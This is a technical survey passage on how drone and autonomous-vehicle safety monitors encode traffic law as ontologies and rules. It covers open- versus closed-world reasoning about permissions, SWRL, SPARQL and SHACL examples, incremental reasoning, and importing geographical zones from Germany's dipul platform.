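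Before translating a law, you have to know which parts of it apply. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, divided Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, which of 227 features of a traffic scene each provision concerns. Without help, the model found 96 per cent of the right features, but only 19 per cent of the features it picked were right. For example, it tended to connect a provision that mentions traffic lights with intersections and crosswalks because they often occur together. After a short prompt was trained for each feature, 76 per cent of the model's picks were right, and it still found 95 per cent of the right features.

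Jian and colleagues then had the model derive driving requirements for 896 combinations of features. Their method scored 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do, on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap with a hand-written answer. The best alternatives scored 0.36 and 0.39. However, word overlap is a poor measure of whether a rule is right, since a rule with the wrong speed limit differs from the correct one by only one word. The output is also still text, so somebody has to turn it into logic before a reasoner can use it.

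In aviation, *World2Rules* (Wang et al., 2026) instead learns rules from reports of past violations. A language model extracts facts from the reports, and a logic program then searches for rules that fit them and discards inconsistent ones. On 300 reports, the system had an F1 score, which penalises both missed violations and false alarms, of 94.0 per cent, against 70.4 for GPT-4o writing rules directly. Since it raised no false alarms, that score implies it caught about 89 per cent of the violations. Much of the gain seems to come from having software check the model's work. But rules learned this way cover only what has already gone wrong often enough to appear in reports, and a supervisor also needs rules for rare events.

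These studies used models well behind the best ones of late 2026, so their accuracy figures probably understate what is now possible. A better model should make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or". Its output may also depend less on the wording of the prompt, a problem that *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation* (2026) reports in earlier systems for drone instructions. Missing information is a harder problem. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested how well aerospace requirements could be translated into temporal logic and found that the most common failures came from texts that did not state when an action should happen. Even a better model would have to guess the missing time or ask for it.

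Somebody therefore has to check the translation, and the supervisor may be unable to read it. The four-stage method of Zin and colleagues also produces a description of the scene and a short explanation in English, which a supervisor can read. But the model writes both the explanation and the code, and the two may not agree. It would be safer for the model to draft a requirement in FRETISH and for the supervisor to correct it and try it on a few sample flights. FRET would then translate the requirement into logic by fixed rules, so the supervisor would only have to check a sentence in English.

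## Ontologies and reasoning from incomplete knowledge

The altitude rule works only if the person who writes it and the software that records the flight use `C3UAV` and `hasCurrentAltitude` in the same sense. A plain list of variables doesn't record what its names mean, so only the programmer knows. The list may contain `class = "C3"` and `alt = 130`, but nothing in it connects C3 with drones in general. An ontology states such connections in a form that a reasoner can use. Sieber and colleagues divide these statements into class knowledge, which holds in general (every C3 drone is a drone), and factual knowledge, which describes particular things (Hexacopter_1 is a drone, and its operator is John Doe). Logicians call these the TBox and the ABox, respectively.

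### Rules for classes and unstated facts

Class knowledge lets one rule cover many things. The swimming pool rule begins with `UAV(?d)`, and it applies to a C3 drone even if nobody has recorded that this drone is a UAV, because the reasoner works that out from the drone's class. The same rule names a single pool, however, and nobody could write one rule per zone for a whole country. German air traffic law creates several hundred thousand geographical zones, according to *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2509250020*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register. Schnakenbeck, Sieber and colleagues (2024), in *Prävention und Beseitigung von Fehlerursachen im Kontext von unbemannten Fahrzeugen*, write a rule for a whole class of areas instead. Without its command to stop the vehicle, it is roughly:

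```
UGV(?v) ^ hasPosition(?v, ?p)
^ RestrictedArea(?a) ^ isWithin(?p, ?a)
-> Fault(?v, "vehicle is in a restricted area")
```

A UGV is an unmanned ground vehicle. If somebody adds a restricted area to the ontology during the mission, this rule covers it immediately. That is useful because, as Schnakenbeck and colleagues point out, people may not know beforehand where such areas are, and the areas can change.

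A reasoner can also supply facts that nobody recorded. Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues (2024), in *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition*, give an example from road traffic. A driver is by definition a human who drives some vehicle, and nothing is both a driver and a pedestrian:

Driver ≡ Human ⊓ ∃drives.Vehicle

Driver ⊓ Pedestrian ⊑ ⊥

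Here ⊓ means "and", ∃drives.Vehicle is the class of things that drive at least one vehicle, and "⊑ ⊥" means that the class on the left is empty. Suppose the data contain three facts: h is a human, v is a vehicle, and h drives v. By the first line, h is a driver, and by the second, h is not a pedestrian. Neither conclusion is in the data. One of the sample requirements tells an automated car to adapt its speed wherever the absence of pedestrians is not guaranteed. Without the two definitions, a program would have to treat everyone sitting in a car as a possible pedestrian. (Westhofen and colleagues search recorded test drives and don't monitor a moving car, but the inference is the same.)

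A *model* is a complete description of a possible world that agrees with every statement in the ontology and every recorded fact. A conclusion follows from the ontology and the recorded facts if it is true in all the models. Reasoning this way can reach conclusions that looking up facts one at a time would miss. In the traffic ontology, for example, a parking spot is either a parking lane or a walkway. If a car stands on a parking spot of unknown type, it follows that the spot is one of the two, but not which one.

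### Building the ontology from law and expertise

Sieber and colleagues build their ontology from small modules, one for each regulation, and call these modules *ontology design patterns*. In *MODL*, Shimizu, Hirt and Hitzler (2019) use the term more narrowly, for a small, self-contained ontology that addresses a problem found in many domains, such as recording a trajectory or the origin of some data. They call a pattern adapted to a particular use a module, so an ontology of one German regulation would be a module by their definition. The practical benefit is much the same, since people can maintain or replace one part without rewriting the rest.

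The drone missions needed four of these patterns. Ontologies of Regulations 2019/947 and 2019/945 already existed. Sieber and colleagues made new ones for the Luftverkehrs-Ordnung, the German regulation that defines the zones, and for Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/1058, which introduces two further drone classes. They added an application ontology with the vocabulary for a mission's goals, geofence (the area the drone must not leave), safe landing point and error types. An *alignment ontology* imports all five and states which classes in one are the same as, or subclasses of, classes in another.

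Mistakes in these links can be hard to notice. European law distinguishes an unmanned aircraft from an unmanned aircraft *system*, which also includes the equipment for controlling the aircraft remotely. If somebody declares the two classes equivalent, the reasoner will treat the aircraft and its ground equipment together as an aircraft. Declarations about relations can cause similar mistakes. For example, a drone ontology might declare that anything with a human operator is a drone. OWL uses such a declaration to draw conclusions, not to check data, so if somebody later adds a ship with an operator, the reasoner concludes that the ship is a drone and applies the altitude rules to it. It finds a contradiction only if the ontology also states that no ship is a drone.

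Ships are a realistic addition because the group's method for building these ontologies covers air, land and water. *Acquisition and formalization of knowledge to ensure safe behavior* (Sieber, Worpenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts identify the regulations that bear on a vehicle's behaviour, extract and formalise the relevant knowledge, and link the results across the three kinds of vehicle. Engineers and public lawyers developed the method together, which seems sensible given how much depends on how a legal text is interpreted.

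The main drawback is the expert labour required. The 2024 paper describes acquiring expertise as complex, labour-intensive and much more than transferring knowledge into a machine-readable format. *CQ4OE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, gives some idea of why. It identifies which classes and statements in six existing ontologies are needed to answer 118 questions. An annotator made a first attempt and two experts reviewed it. They revised the work on 17 questions, ten of them about the largest ontology. So even with a finished ontology, trained people initially disagreed on about one question in seven.

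Language models can help build ontologies. Li and colleagues tested nine models and found that they recovered the terms in a question more reliably than they built relations, class hierarchies and logical statements. For example, to answer "Which plants eat animals?", an ontology needs the terms "plant", "animal" and "eats", which are in the question. It also needs a class of carnivorous plants, with the statements that they are plants and that each eats some animal. The same weakness would matter in traffic law, where the words "driver" and "pedestrian" are easy to spot, but the ontology also needs to state that nobody is both at once.

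Language models do better when most of the ontology already exists. In *OntoExtend*, Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues (2026) removed classes from ontologies belonging to a European research project and to Bosch, and had language models fill the gaps so that the ontologies could answer 39 questions. The drafts passed all the functional tests, and ontology engineers judged that they needed minor to moderate revision. Updating an ontology after a change in the law is a similar task, though a new law may not fit the existing classes as neatly as the removed material did.

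It isn't clear how easily people can add what they left out at the start. The 2023 paper warns that this is very difficult, but the 2024 paper says further patterns can be included later. Both may be right. Importing another file is easy, but if the first version records permission as a yes-or-no property of a drone and a new regulation makes permission depend on the zone and the hour, somebody has to replace that property and rewrite every rule that uses it.

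### A zone that needs permission

Permission is also the hardest test of how an ontology handles missing information. OWL reasoners make the *open-world assumption*, under which anything that is neither recorded nor implied by the records is unknown. Similarly, if an address book has no telephone number for a friend, people don't conclude that the friend has no telephone. Most databases make the *closed-world assumption*, under which anything missing is taken to be false. People read a railway timetable this way, concluding that there is no train at 10:15 if it doesn't show one.

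The driver example shows the difference when Westhofen and colleagues add a second moment for which there are no data. It still follows that at some point h is not a pedestrian, because h was driving at the first moment, but not that h is never a pedestrian, since h may have got out of the car by the second.

Sieber and colleagues argue that the open-world assumption suits safety because information about a flight is always incomplete, so a reasoner shouldn't conclude that the flight is safe just because it has found no violation. A recorded altitude of 130 m, however, is enough to establish a violation of the 120 m limit, whatever else is unknown. This argument works well when a violation consists of something present, such as a height or a position, but many of the German rules on zones are about something absent.

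Drones in Germany may fly over a hospital, or within 100 metres of its boundary, only with explicit consent from its operator or the competent body, according to *Conditions for flying into geographical zones* on dipul, the German government's platform for drone users. A useful rule for a supervisor would report a danger when a drone is in a hospital zone without permission for that zone. If a drone enters the zone and the ontology contains no permission, these facts are consistent both with models in which the drone has no permission and with models in which it has a permission that nobody recorded. The reasoner reports nothing, because it can only conclude that the drone lacks permission if this is true in every model.

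Rewriting the condition doesn't help, because SWRL cannot test whether a fact is missing. A rule can refer to an OWL class defined with "not", but that condition holds only if the ontology entails that there is no permission, which the reasoner cannot establish here. The monitor therefore misses a violation, which is more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

The simplest solution is to drop the permission condition and treat the zone as forbidden. In one of the 2024 missions, the monitor warned before take-off that the drone could reach its fourth goal only by leaving the geofence or by flying over a zone "without permission". Sieber and colleagues describe the underlying rule only as a restriction on flying over such zones. An outright ban would produce the same warning without checking for permission, and the warning would be correct as long as nobody had obtained it. However, the ban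 would also produce the warning for operators who had permission.

Their rule for residential areas, a minimum altitude of 100 metres, is a bigger simplification. According to dipul, a drone may fly over residential property at any height the other rules allow if the owner or another authorised user consents, or if the drone weighs at most 250 grams and cannot record or transmit images, sound or other people's radio signals. Any other flight must stay at least 100 metres up and meet further conditions. It must serve a legitimate purpose that the operator cannot achieve over other land, and consent must be impossible to obtain with reasonable effort. The operator must protect people's privacy and normally inform them beforehand. The flight must not take place between 22:00 and 6:00 or exceed certain noise levels. The simple rule therefore reports some lawful flights as violations and misses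 some unlawful ones.

### Recording or assuming an absence

One remedy is to state the absence explicitly. Before take-off, somebody goes through the zones in the mission area and records, for each drone and zone, either a permission or the lack of one. The rule then needs no negation:

```
UAV(?d) ^ HospitalZone(?z) ^ isInside(?d, ?z)
^ lacksPermissionFor(?d, ?z)
-> MediumDanger(?d, "in hospital zone without permission")
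```

This keeps everything in SWRL, but it assumes that somebody has checked every pair of drone and zone. Five drones and 200 zones make 1,000 pairs. If a new zone appears during a flight, the ontology has no statement about it, and the monitor again raises no alarm. If a drone gets permission and nobody deletes the old statement that it has none, the ontology contains both statements. The monitor then gives a false alarm or, if the ontology declares the two relations incompatible, the reasoner finds a contradiction. In this kind of logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the reasoner can't draw useful conclusions until somebody removes it.

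A shorter way is to declare a list complete, for example by stating that drone 1 has permission for zones A and B and nothing else. A reasoner can then conclude that drone 1 has no permission for the hospital, but only if the ontology also includes the fact that the hospital is neither A nor B, because in OWL two different names can refer to the same zone.

Another remedy is to leave the ontology open and ask a closed-world question about it. SPARQL, the standard query language for this kind of data, can test whether a fact is missing:

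```
SELECT ?d ?z WHERE {
  ?z a :HospitalZone .
  ?d :isInside ?z .
  FILTER NOT EXISTS { ?d :hasPermissionFor ?z }
}
```

The query returns every drone that is in a hospital zone without a recorded permission. Nobody has to list the permissions that drones lack, and the query still works when new zones are added. However, it now relies on people having recorded every permission that exists. The report should therefore read "no permission recorded", so that a supervisor who has a letter of permission from the hospital knows to ignore the report.

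The query also has to account for official permits. *Geografische Genehmigung für unbemannte Fluggeräte Erteilung*, a description of this public service, explains that an operator who wants to cross a zone but cannot get the facility's consent can apply to the authorities for a permit. A query that looked only for the hospital's consent would raise a false alarm about a drone with such a permit. The ontology can solve this by making consents and permits two kinds of permission, so that the query can look for either. But an ordinary SPARQL query searches only the stored facts, so the reasoner has to do the open-world reasoning and store its conclusions before the query applies the closed-world test.

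SHACL, a standard language for checking data, offers a third remedy. Its user describes the shape that the data should have, and a program lists whatever does not fit. If the software records each flight through a hospital zone as an individual, the shape is short:

```
:HospitalFlightShape a sh:NodeShape ;
  sh:targetClass :HospitalFlight ;
  sh:property [ sh:path :hasPermission ; sh:minCount 1 ] .
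```

A flight with no recorded permission fails the check. Writing the same requirement as an OWL statement, "every hospital flight has some permission", would be a mistake, because an OWL reasoner would treat it as a fact and infer that the drone has a permission that nobody has recorded. Companies already use SHACL for checks of this kind. In the Bosch part of their project, Lippolis and colleagues had the language model write SHACL shapes because the company's compliance software needed them. Like the query, the hospital-flight shape assumes that the records of permissions are complete. It also depends on another program recording the flight as soon as the drone enters the zone.

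How reasonable these assumptions are depends on the relation. Operators hold their own permissions, so it is reasonable to expect a complete list and treat an unlisted permission as not granted. For accidents, a drone needs consent from the head of operations to fly within 100 metres of the site, but dipul explains that its map cannot show all such zones because nobody can determine their places and times in advance. A monitor that treated unlisted accident sites as nonexistent would be wrong whenever an accident had just happened, and a drone that monitors traffic is quite likely to encounter one. It therefore makes sense to use the closed-world assumption for permissions and the open-world assumption for accidents.

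### Keeping the reasoning decidable

Reasoning over OWL ontologies with unrestricted SWRL rules is *undecidable*, which means that no program can always finish with the right answer about whether a statement follows from such an ontology. The description logics on which OWL is based avoid this by limiting what people can write.

The trouble comes from things without names. Suppose an ontology contains the statements that every cell has a cell to its right and that every cell has a cell above it. A single named cell then implies infinitely many unnamed ones. This alone does no harm, because the cells can branch like a tree, and a reasoner can stop when the branches start to repeat. But a SWRL rule can join the branches:

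```
right(?x, ?y) ^ up(?y, ?z) ^ up(?x, ?w) ^ right(?w, ?v)
-> sameAs(?z, ?v)
```

Going right and then up now leads to the same cell as going up and then right, so the tree becomes an infinite grid. More OWL statements can give each cell one of several kinds of tile and limit which tiles may be neighbours. The ontology is then free of contradiction exactly when tiles of those kinds can cover an infinite floor within those limits. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that no algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles. A reasoner that could check every ontology with SWRL rules for contradictions would be such an algorithm, so it cannot exist.

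The usual solution is to make the rules *DL-safe*, which means that their variables can stand only for the finitely many individuals named in the ontology. One of the test scenes that Westhofen and colleagues generated has 46 individuals, so a rule with three variables has at most 46³ = 97,336 instances. A reasoner could replace the rule with these variable-free instances, without applying it to the unnamed cells.

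DL-safe rules miss some conclusions. Suppose the data state only that h is a driver. By the definition of a driver, h drives some vehicle, but that vehicle has no name, so a DL-safe rule with the condition `drives(?h, ?v)` does not apply to h. Rule writers can often avoid this by using the condition `Driver(?h)` instead and relying on the ontology to define drivers in terms of vehicles. The altitude and hospital rules are unaffected because the software names every drone and zone.

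Rules that calculate new numbers need similar care. Schnakenbeck and colleagues have a rule meant to halve a vehicle's speed when it is about to enter a restricted area. SWRL cannot delete the old speed, so the rule only adds a second speed, half the first. If the reasoner applies the rule to this result, it gets a quarter of the original speed, then an eighth, and so on without end. Other software has to carry out the command once and replace the recorded speed.

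Decidable reasoning can still be slow. For the temporal queries that Westhofen and colleagues study, the worst-case time grows exponentially even with a fairly simple description logic. Their fastest benchmark run took 25.54 seconds to analyse 20 seconds of traffic, and some runs reached the ten-hour limit. These times may be acceptable for test data but are far too slow for a supervisor waiting for a warning.

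### When the monitor reports nothing

Sieber and colleagues argue that a drone may be unsafe even when its monitor raises no alarm, because people know only a limited number of unsafe patterns and information about the situation is incomplete. They connect both reasons with the open-world assumption. Their conclusion is right, but missing rules and missing facts need different treatment.

A missing fact, such as the hospital permission or the altitude of a drone with a failed altimeter, leaves an existing rule undecided until the fact is recorded. A program can find these gaps by listing the conditions of each rule that it can neither confirm nor rule out. The altitude rule ignores a failed altimeter, but a SHACL shape requiring every C3 drone to have a current altitude would report it. The monitor could then give the verdict "not yet known" for the altitude rule, which would be better than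 silence because the supervisor can't tell silence from a crash of the monitor.

Adding facts to the ontology doesn't make up for a missing rule. If nobody has written the hospital rule, the monitor won't report a violation, even if the ontology contains the drone's exact position, the hospital's boundary and a signed refusal of consent.

The open-world assumption does not solve this problem. Without a hospital rule, the reasoner leaves open whether the drone is free of danger. But it does the same for every drone that breaks no written rule, including one locked in a cupboard, because the rules can only conclude that there is an error, never that a drone is safe. The supervisor therefore cannot use the reasoner's answer to distinguish the hospital case from the cupboard case.

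If the ontology's if-then rules are replaced with a definition, the open-world assumption still guards against missing data but no longer against missing rules. Suppose a drone is defined as being in danger *if and only if* it is above 120 m or over an open pool. A drone is flying over a hospital at 50 m, and the data include the fact that it is not over a pool. The reasoner now concludes that the drone is not in danger, because the definition omits hospitals. If the altitude were missing, the open-world assumption would still prevent this conclusion.

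To find missing rules, people have to compare the rule set with its sources. The German provision lists eleven kinds of zone, from aerodromes to accident sites, and a program could check that at least one rule mentions each of them. This closed-world check on the rules assumes that the list is complete, but the same provision lets the transport ministry define further zones. The check also cannot find a hazard that no regulation mentions. As Sieber, Worpenberg and colleagues point out, no verification method can use safety knowledge that nobody has formalised, so a more powerful monitor would not help.

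Even a complete set of prohibitions would not cover whether the mission succeeds. A drone that hovers over its starting point until the battery runs low may break no rule. Schnakenbeck and colleagues therefore combine in-flight rules with a pre-flight check of the mission plan, and find that neither is enough to guarantee a mission without faults. The pre-flight check relies on incomplete and unchanging assumptions about the surroundings, and the in-flight rules are not designed to make the mission succeed.

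## Keeping the knowledge base current during operation

A knowledge base that is correct at take-off soon goes out of date as the drone moves, so the system of Sieber and colleagues updates and checks it repeatedly throughout the mission. In each round, the drone writes its latest observations and actions into the ontology as facts. A reasoner then applies the rules and attaches an error to the drone whenever all the conditions of a rule hold. The system reports any new error to the supervisor immediately. The reasoner does not check what happens between rounds, so at 15 metres per second and one round every two seconds, a drone could cut 30 metres across the corner of a zone without triggering a report.

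### What can change

Most updates change a value, such as the drone's altitude, its position or the time. The classes, zones and rules stay as they were.

Other updates add an object, such as a second aircraft or the zone around a new accident site. A SWRL rule written for a whole class covers the new object in the next round, but a requirement in temporal logic may not. DyKnow, a framework from Linköping University for reasoning over streams of data, checks such requirements as the data arrive. Heintz explains in *Semantically Grounded Stream Reasoning Integrated with ROS* that the set of objects has to stay fixed while DyKnow evaluates a formula. One sample formula requires all other drones to stay more than ten metres from drone 1. If another drone arrives after the evaluation has begun, the formula doesn't cover it until somebody starts a new evaluation with a larger set.

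The system also has to remove objects from the knowledge base. *Stream Reasoning in DyKnow*, by Heintz, Kvarnström and Doherty, describes a traffic-monitoring design in which a program starts a separate position estimate for each new car and removes the estimate when the camera has not detected the car for some time. Someone has to choose a time limit long enough to keep a car in the knowledge base while it passes under a bridge, but short enough that the rules soon stop applying to cars that have left.

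The rarest updates add or amend a rule. The reasoner then has to withdraw its conclusions from the old version and apply the new one to the facts it already has. Sieber and colleagues send the rules to the drone before the mission and don't describe changing them in flight. DyKnow can add and remove monitoring formulas as the drone carries out its plan, using formulas that a planner produces together with the plan. But a rule that a supervisor types in during a flight would probably not be checked for conflicts as it could be beforehand.

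### An old value that stays behind

Suppose a C3 drone climbs to 131 m. The software stores this altitude, and the altitude rule attaches the error `MinorHarm`. The drone then descends to 118 m, and the software adds the new altitude but does not delete the old one. The result depends on whether the ontology declares `hasCurrentAltitude` *functional*, meaning that each thing can have at most one value for it.

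If the altitude relation is functional, 131 and 118 contradict each other and the whole ontology becomes inconsistent, so one mishandled altitude also disables the rules on swimming pools and hospitals. If the relation is not functional, the drone has two altitudes. The old one still meets the rule's condition for a violation, so the monitor reports one for the rest of the flight. A supervisor will soon learn to ignore this report, and will then have no way of noticing if the drone climbs too high again. The contradiction is worse during a flight, but developers are much more likely to discover it in testing.

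The same mistake with a relation between two things can make the reasoner treat different things as identical. Suppose the ontology allows a drone to be in only one zone at a time, and the software records that the drone is in the hospital zone without deleting the earlier record that it is in the pool zone. Unless the ontology also states that the two names refer to different zones, the reasoner concludes that they refer to the same zone and applies every rule about the pool to the hospital as well.

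The remedy is to replace the value in a single operation, which SPARQL also supports:

```
DELETE { :drone1 :hasCurrentAltitude ?old }
INSERT { :drone1 :hasCurrentAltitude 118.0 }
WHERE  { OPTIONAL { :drone1 :hasCurrentAltitude ?old } }
```

If the software deletes and adds in separate steps, a reasoner that starts between them finds no altitude and reports nothing.

As long as the ontology stays consistent, outdated facts can cause false alarms in SWRL but cannot hide a violation, because an extra fact never cancels a conclusion. The closed-world query for permissions can miss a violation, because if a permission expires and nobody deletes it, the query still finds it.

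Values can also arrive in the wrong order. Heintz distinguishes the *valid time* of a piece of data, when it was true, from its *available time*, when it reached the program that needs it. An object that software extracts from a photograph may become available five time units after the photograph was taken. If a delayed altitude reading of 131 m arrives after the newer reading of 118 m, software that keeps the last value to arrive will restore the old one. DyKnow lets its user set a maximum delay for a stream, such as 100 milliseconds, and a component at the receiving end can reorder the data or discard data that arrives too late.

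### Withdrawing conclusions

Correcting the altitude doesn't necessarily remove the error. Many reasoners compute all conclusions in advance and store them to answer queries quickly, and the stored `MinorHarm` is now wrong. The simplest solution is to discard all the conclusions and recompute them, but this repeats much work when only one number has changed. *Incremental* reasoning recomputes only what the change affects.

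Adding a fact is fairly easy, since the reasoner only needs to apply the rules that use it. Deleting one is harder because a conclusion can have more than one justification. For example, a drone may hover where a pool and a hospital zone overlap, and a separate rule for each may conclude `InDanger(drone1)`. If the drone drifts away from the pool but stays in the hospital zone, the reasoner must keep this conclusion because the hospital rule still supports it.

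*Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations* (Hu, Motik and Horrocks, 2017) compares several ways of handling this. *Delete/Rederive* removes everything that depended on the deleted fact, including `InDanger`, then searches for other justifications, finds the hospital rule and restores `InDanger`. *Backward/Forward* searches for another justification before it deletes anything. *Counting* stores the number of justifications for each conclusion and deletes a conclusion only if that number reaches zero. Here the number falls from two to one, so `InDanger` remains.

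Counting avoids the search but fails when conclusions can support each other. Suppose a drone is in contact if it has a link to the ground station or to another drone that is in contact. Drones 1 and 2 are linked to each other, and drone 1 is also linked to the station. If the station link fails, each drone still has the other as a justification for being in contact, so neither count reaches zero. Delete/Rederive would remove both conclusions and not restore them, because neither can be derived without the other. An ontology can contain such circles unintentionally. When an alignment ontology declares a class in one regulation equivalent to a class in another, membership in each class justifies membership in the other.

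The search for other justifications can be slow. In an example adapted from Hu and colleagues, a thousand drones are all in one large zone, and each is also in its own small zone. A rule marks two zones as connected if some drone is in both. Deriving the connections takes a few thousand steps. If every drone then leaves its small zone, the reasoner has to check whether any drone still connects each small zone to the large one. It may go through all thousand drones for each small zone, which makes a million checks. Hu and colleagues combined Counting with the other two methods to avoid much of this search. The combinations were usually significantly faster, sometimes by orders of magnitude, and also handled circular support.

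Incremental reasoning is not always worthwhile. *A Differential Datalog Interpreter* (2023) notes that deletion is often much slower than addition, and that if all the facts disappear, starting again takes no work, whereas Delete/Rederive still processes them one by one. A single drone seems well suited to incremental reasoning, since a few values change every second while hundreds of zones and classes stay the same. But these methods are for datalog, a rule language that covers SWRL rules and a restricted part of OWL called OWL 2 RL. OWL 2 RL can't express, for example, that a parking spot is either a parking lane or a walkway.

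Sieber and colleagues describe a reasoner that works through all the rules after each update. To reduce this work, they suggest removing regulations the mission doesn't need and switching off rules that don't apply. This is simple and probably effective, but switching off a rule by mistake has the same effect as leaving it out.

### From sensor data to facts

An altitude is usually an estimate, although it looks like a direct reading and the software can copy it into the ontology with little more than a change of format. In the traffic-monitoring design, a program combines satellite positioning with motion sensors to estimate the helicopter's position and orientation. *Ontology Based Introspection* (2015) gives the example of an object's speed, which software obtains by filtering a series of positions. The ontology receives the resulting number without its margin of error.

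To establish a fact such as `isAbove(drone1, Outdoor-Pool_1)`, a program has to work out whether the drone's position is inside the pool's zone, using the corners stored in the ontology. A common method is to draw a line from the drone in one direction and count how often it crosses the zone's boundary. If the count is odd, the drone is inside. For example, in a triangular zone with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 10), a line to the right from (2, 3) crosses the boundary once, at (7, 3), so that point is inside. A line to the right from (−2, 3) crosses it twice, so that point is outside.

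SWRL has no built-in test of this kind, so other software has to do the calculation. Coelho, Austin and Blackburn (2018), in *The Data-Ontology-Rule Footing*, found it easier to store a set of coordinates as one text string, which a separate routine unpacks when a rule needs it. The ontology then holds the zone's shape in a form that the reasoner can't interpret. Near the boundary, a position error of three metres can also make a drone outside the zone appear to be inside it, and a drone flying along the edge may set off a series of reports. A margin around the zone would reduce this, but it would also cause reports of some drones that are still outside.

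Cameras require much more processing. In the traffic design, software first works out where the camera is pointing and finds possible vehicles in the image. It then checks whether a car that comes out from behind a building is the same one that went behind it, which is called *anchoring*. A geographic database supplies the road the car is on, and further programs derive relations such as `beside(car1, car2)`. A rule can recognise a reckless overtaking manoeuvre only after these steps. If anchoring gives the same car a new name halfway through the manoeuvre, the rule is applied as if two cars had each done half of it.

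#### Comparing images instead of naming what they show

Every new word in the rules may need another detector. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from images so that similar scenes get similar lists. To express "the gripper is not holding the object", a developer supplies pictures of an empty gripper. The condition holds if the embedding of the current camera image is close enough to that of at least one picture. Temporal operators such as "always" and "until" can then combine these conditions.

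In one example, the distances over four moments are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409. Only the fourth distance exceeds the threshold, so the monitor reports a violation of "always not holding". The report is correct, because the gripper has grasped the object at that moment.

The threshold can be chosen to give the best F1 score on labelled recordings, or to keep missed cases to an acceptable rate. With 19 recordings and a rate of 10 per cent, the second method takes the largest distance at which the condition still held in each recording, ranks these distances, and uses the 18th smallest as the threshold. The rate is statistically guaranteed only if later runs resemble the recordings. In a simple navigation task, the second method raised the share of goal arrivals the monitor recognised from 83 to 93 per cent, but lowered the share of its detections that were correct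 from 87 to 79 per cent.

The F1 score averaged 0.817 on three simulated robot-arm tasks, against 0.790 and 0.751 for two other methods that use embeddings, but it was only 0.593 for sorting blocks. On recordings of real robot arms it was 0.813, and the monitor got the order of events right in four of five episodes. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 0.390, but Kapoor and colleagues used its small two-billion-parameter version, so this is weak evidence about the best current models. They didn't test the method on drones.

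Conditions based on embeddings are much harder for the supervisor to read. A supervisor can understand "altitude 131 m, limit 120 m" without further explanation, but not "distance 0.427, threshold 0.409". Kapoor and colleagues concede that the conditions are not yet fully interpretable. A supervisor could compare the reference picture with the current one, but that wouldn't show which features made the network treat them as similar. Embeddings also lack the ontology's class knowledge, such as the fact that a hospital zone is a geographical zone. A reasonable compromise would be to use embeddings to supply one named fact, such as `aboveCrowd`, to an ordinary rule. The supervisor could then read the rule, but still couldn't see why the fact was true.

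### Importing zones from dipul

More than 30 European countries have platforms that publish zones, so operators don't always have to enter them by hand. Sieber and colleagues import theirs from one of these platforms, dipul, whose interface supplies each zone's type, identifier, upper and lower limits, and corner coordinates. Their software creates an individual in the ontology for every zone that overlaps the mission's geofence. They used this import for the simulated mission in Hamburg but had to create the zones by hand for the real flight, which took place on a small test field.

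The software cuts off any part of a zone that lies outside the geofence. This keeps the ontology small, but it leaves the monitor with no information about zones outside the geofence. If the drone leaves the geofence and flies over a hospital, the supervisor gets a report about the geofence but not about the hospital.

Sieber and colleagues found dipul's data incomplete or outdated in parts, though they prefer it to data from the other available platforms. dipul's *Disclaimer* warns that the information may contain errors and that drone users must respect certain kinds of zone even if the platform doesn't show them. A monitor with a perfect copy of the map could therefore still miss a violation. Such gaps are unavoidable for accident sites, but the warning also covers other kinds of zone.

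DFS, the German air traffic control company, also offers the zones as downloadable files. Under DFS's *Terms of use for provided data on geographical Zones* (2022), only drone manufacturers may use these files, and DFS updates them at regular intervals without notifying users. The importing software therefore has to check for new versions. It should also compare identifiers, so that it can delete zones that no longer exist as well as add new ones. Storing the time of the last import would help a supervisor see how old the zones are.

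According to DFS's *Presentation of UAS zones on the dipul platform* (2026), flights in the map's air traffic zones generally require an individual clearance from air traffic control, with an exception in some zones for flying close to obstacles. Importing all these zones as outright bans would cause false alarms even if the zone data were accurate, as it would for hospital zones.

Sieber and colleagues suggest supplementing the platform with the drone's own sensors. A camera might detect the flashing lights at an accident site before anybody enters the accident on a map. But the drone can only add accidents to the map with any confidence, not remove them, since failing to see an accident is weak evidence that there isn't one.

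### Events and lost sources

A program can also wait for something to change instead of repeating the cycle at fixed intervals. Coelho and colleagues attach *listeners* to the ontology, small programs that run when a specific event occurs. In their simulated military mission, the loss of the radio link between a drone and its pilot triggers a rule that puts the pilot on standby and switches the drone from manual to autonomous control. The rule draws on separate ontologies for the drone, the pilot and the communications. The simulation covered a single scenario with the vehicles' behaviour hard-coded, so it demonstrates the mechanism but not how well it handles many events at once.

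Waiting for events saves computation, but a broken sensor may produce no event at all. Another program has to detect the missing data, for example by reporting an event if no altitude has arrived for one second. If the link is lost, the monitor may detect the failure but have no way to alert the supervisor.

When a sensor fails, another may be able to supply the same information. In most systems, switching to it requires new code, because the programmer has specified which stream supplies which term. Sieber and colleagues' monitor also needs explicit information about where the drone provides each piece of data and in what format. DyKnow instead describes each stream with terms from an ontology. A user requests data by meaning, and the program looks for a stream whose description is the same as the request or more specific. For example, corrected images from camera 1 would satisfy a request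 for corrected images from any camera. Heintz found that this matching took about 50 milliseconds with one relevant description and 110 with 2,000.

That version couldn't change streams during an evaluation. In *DyKnow*, de Leng and Heintz (2016) added a way to reconnect components while a robot is running. They imagine a robot that tracks a ball in a laboratory, has to leave to recharge, and continues tracking with images from a ceiling camera.

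In *Towards Adaptive Semantic Subscriptions for Stream Reasoning in the Robot Operating System*, de Leng and Heintz (2017) tried automatic repair on two small football-playing robots, Piff and Puff. While Piff was reporting the ball's position, the program that finds the edge of the pitch in its images stopped. DyKnow detected the gap, started a new copy of the program, and connected it to the image stream that was still running, which restored the ball positions.

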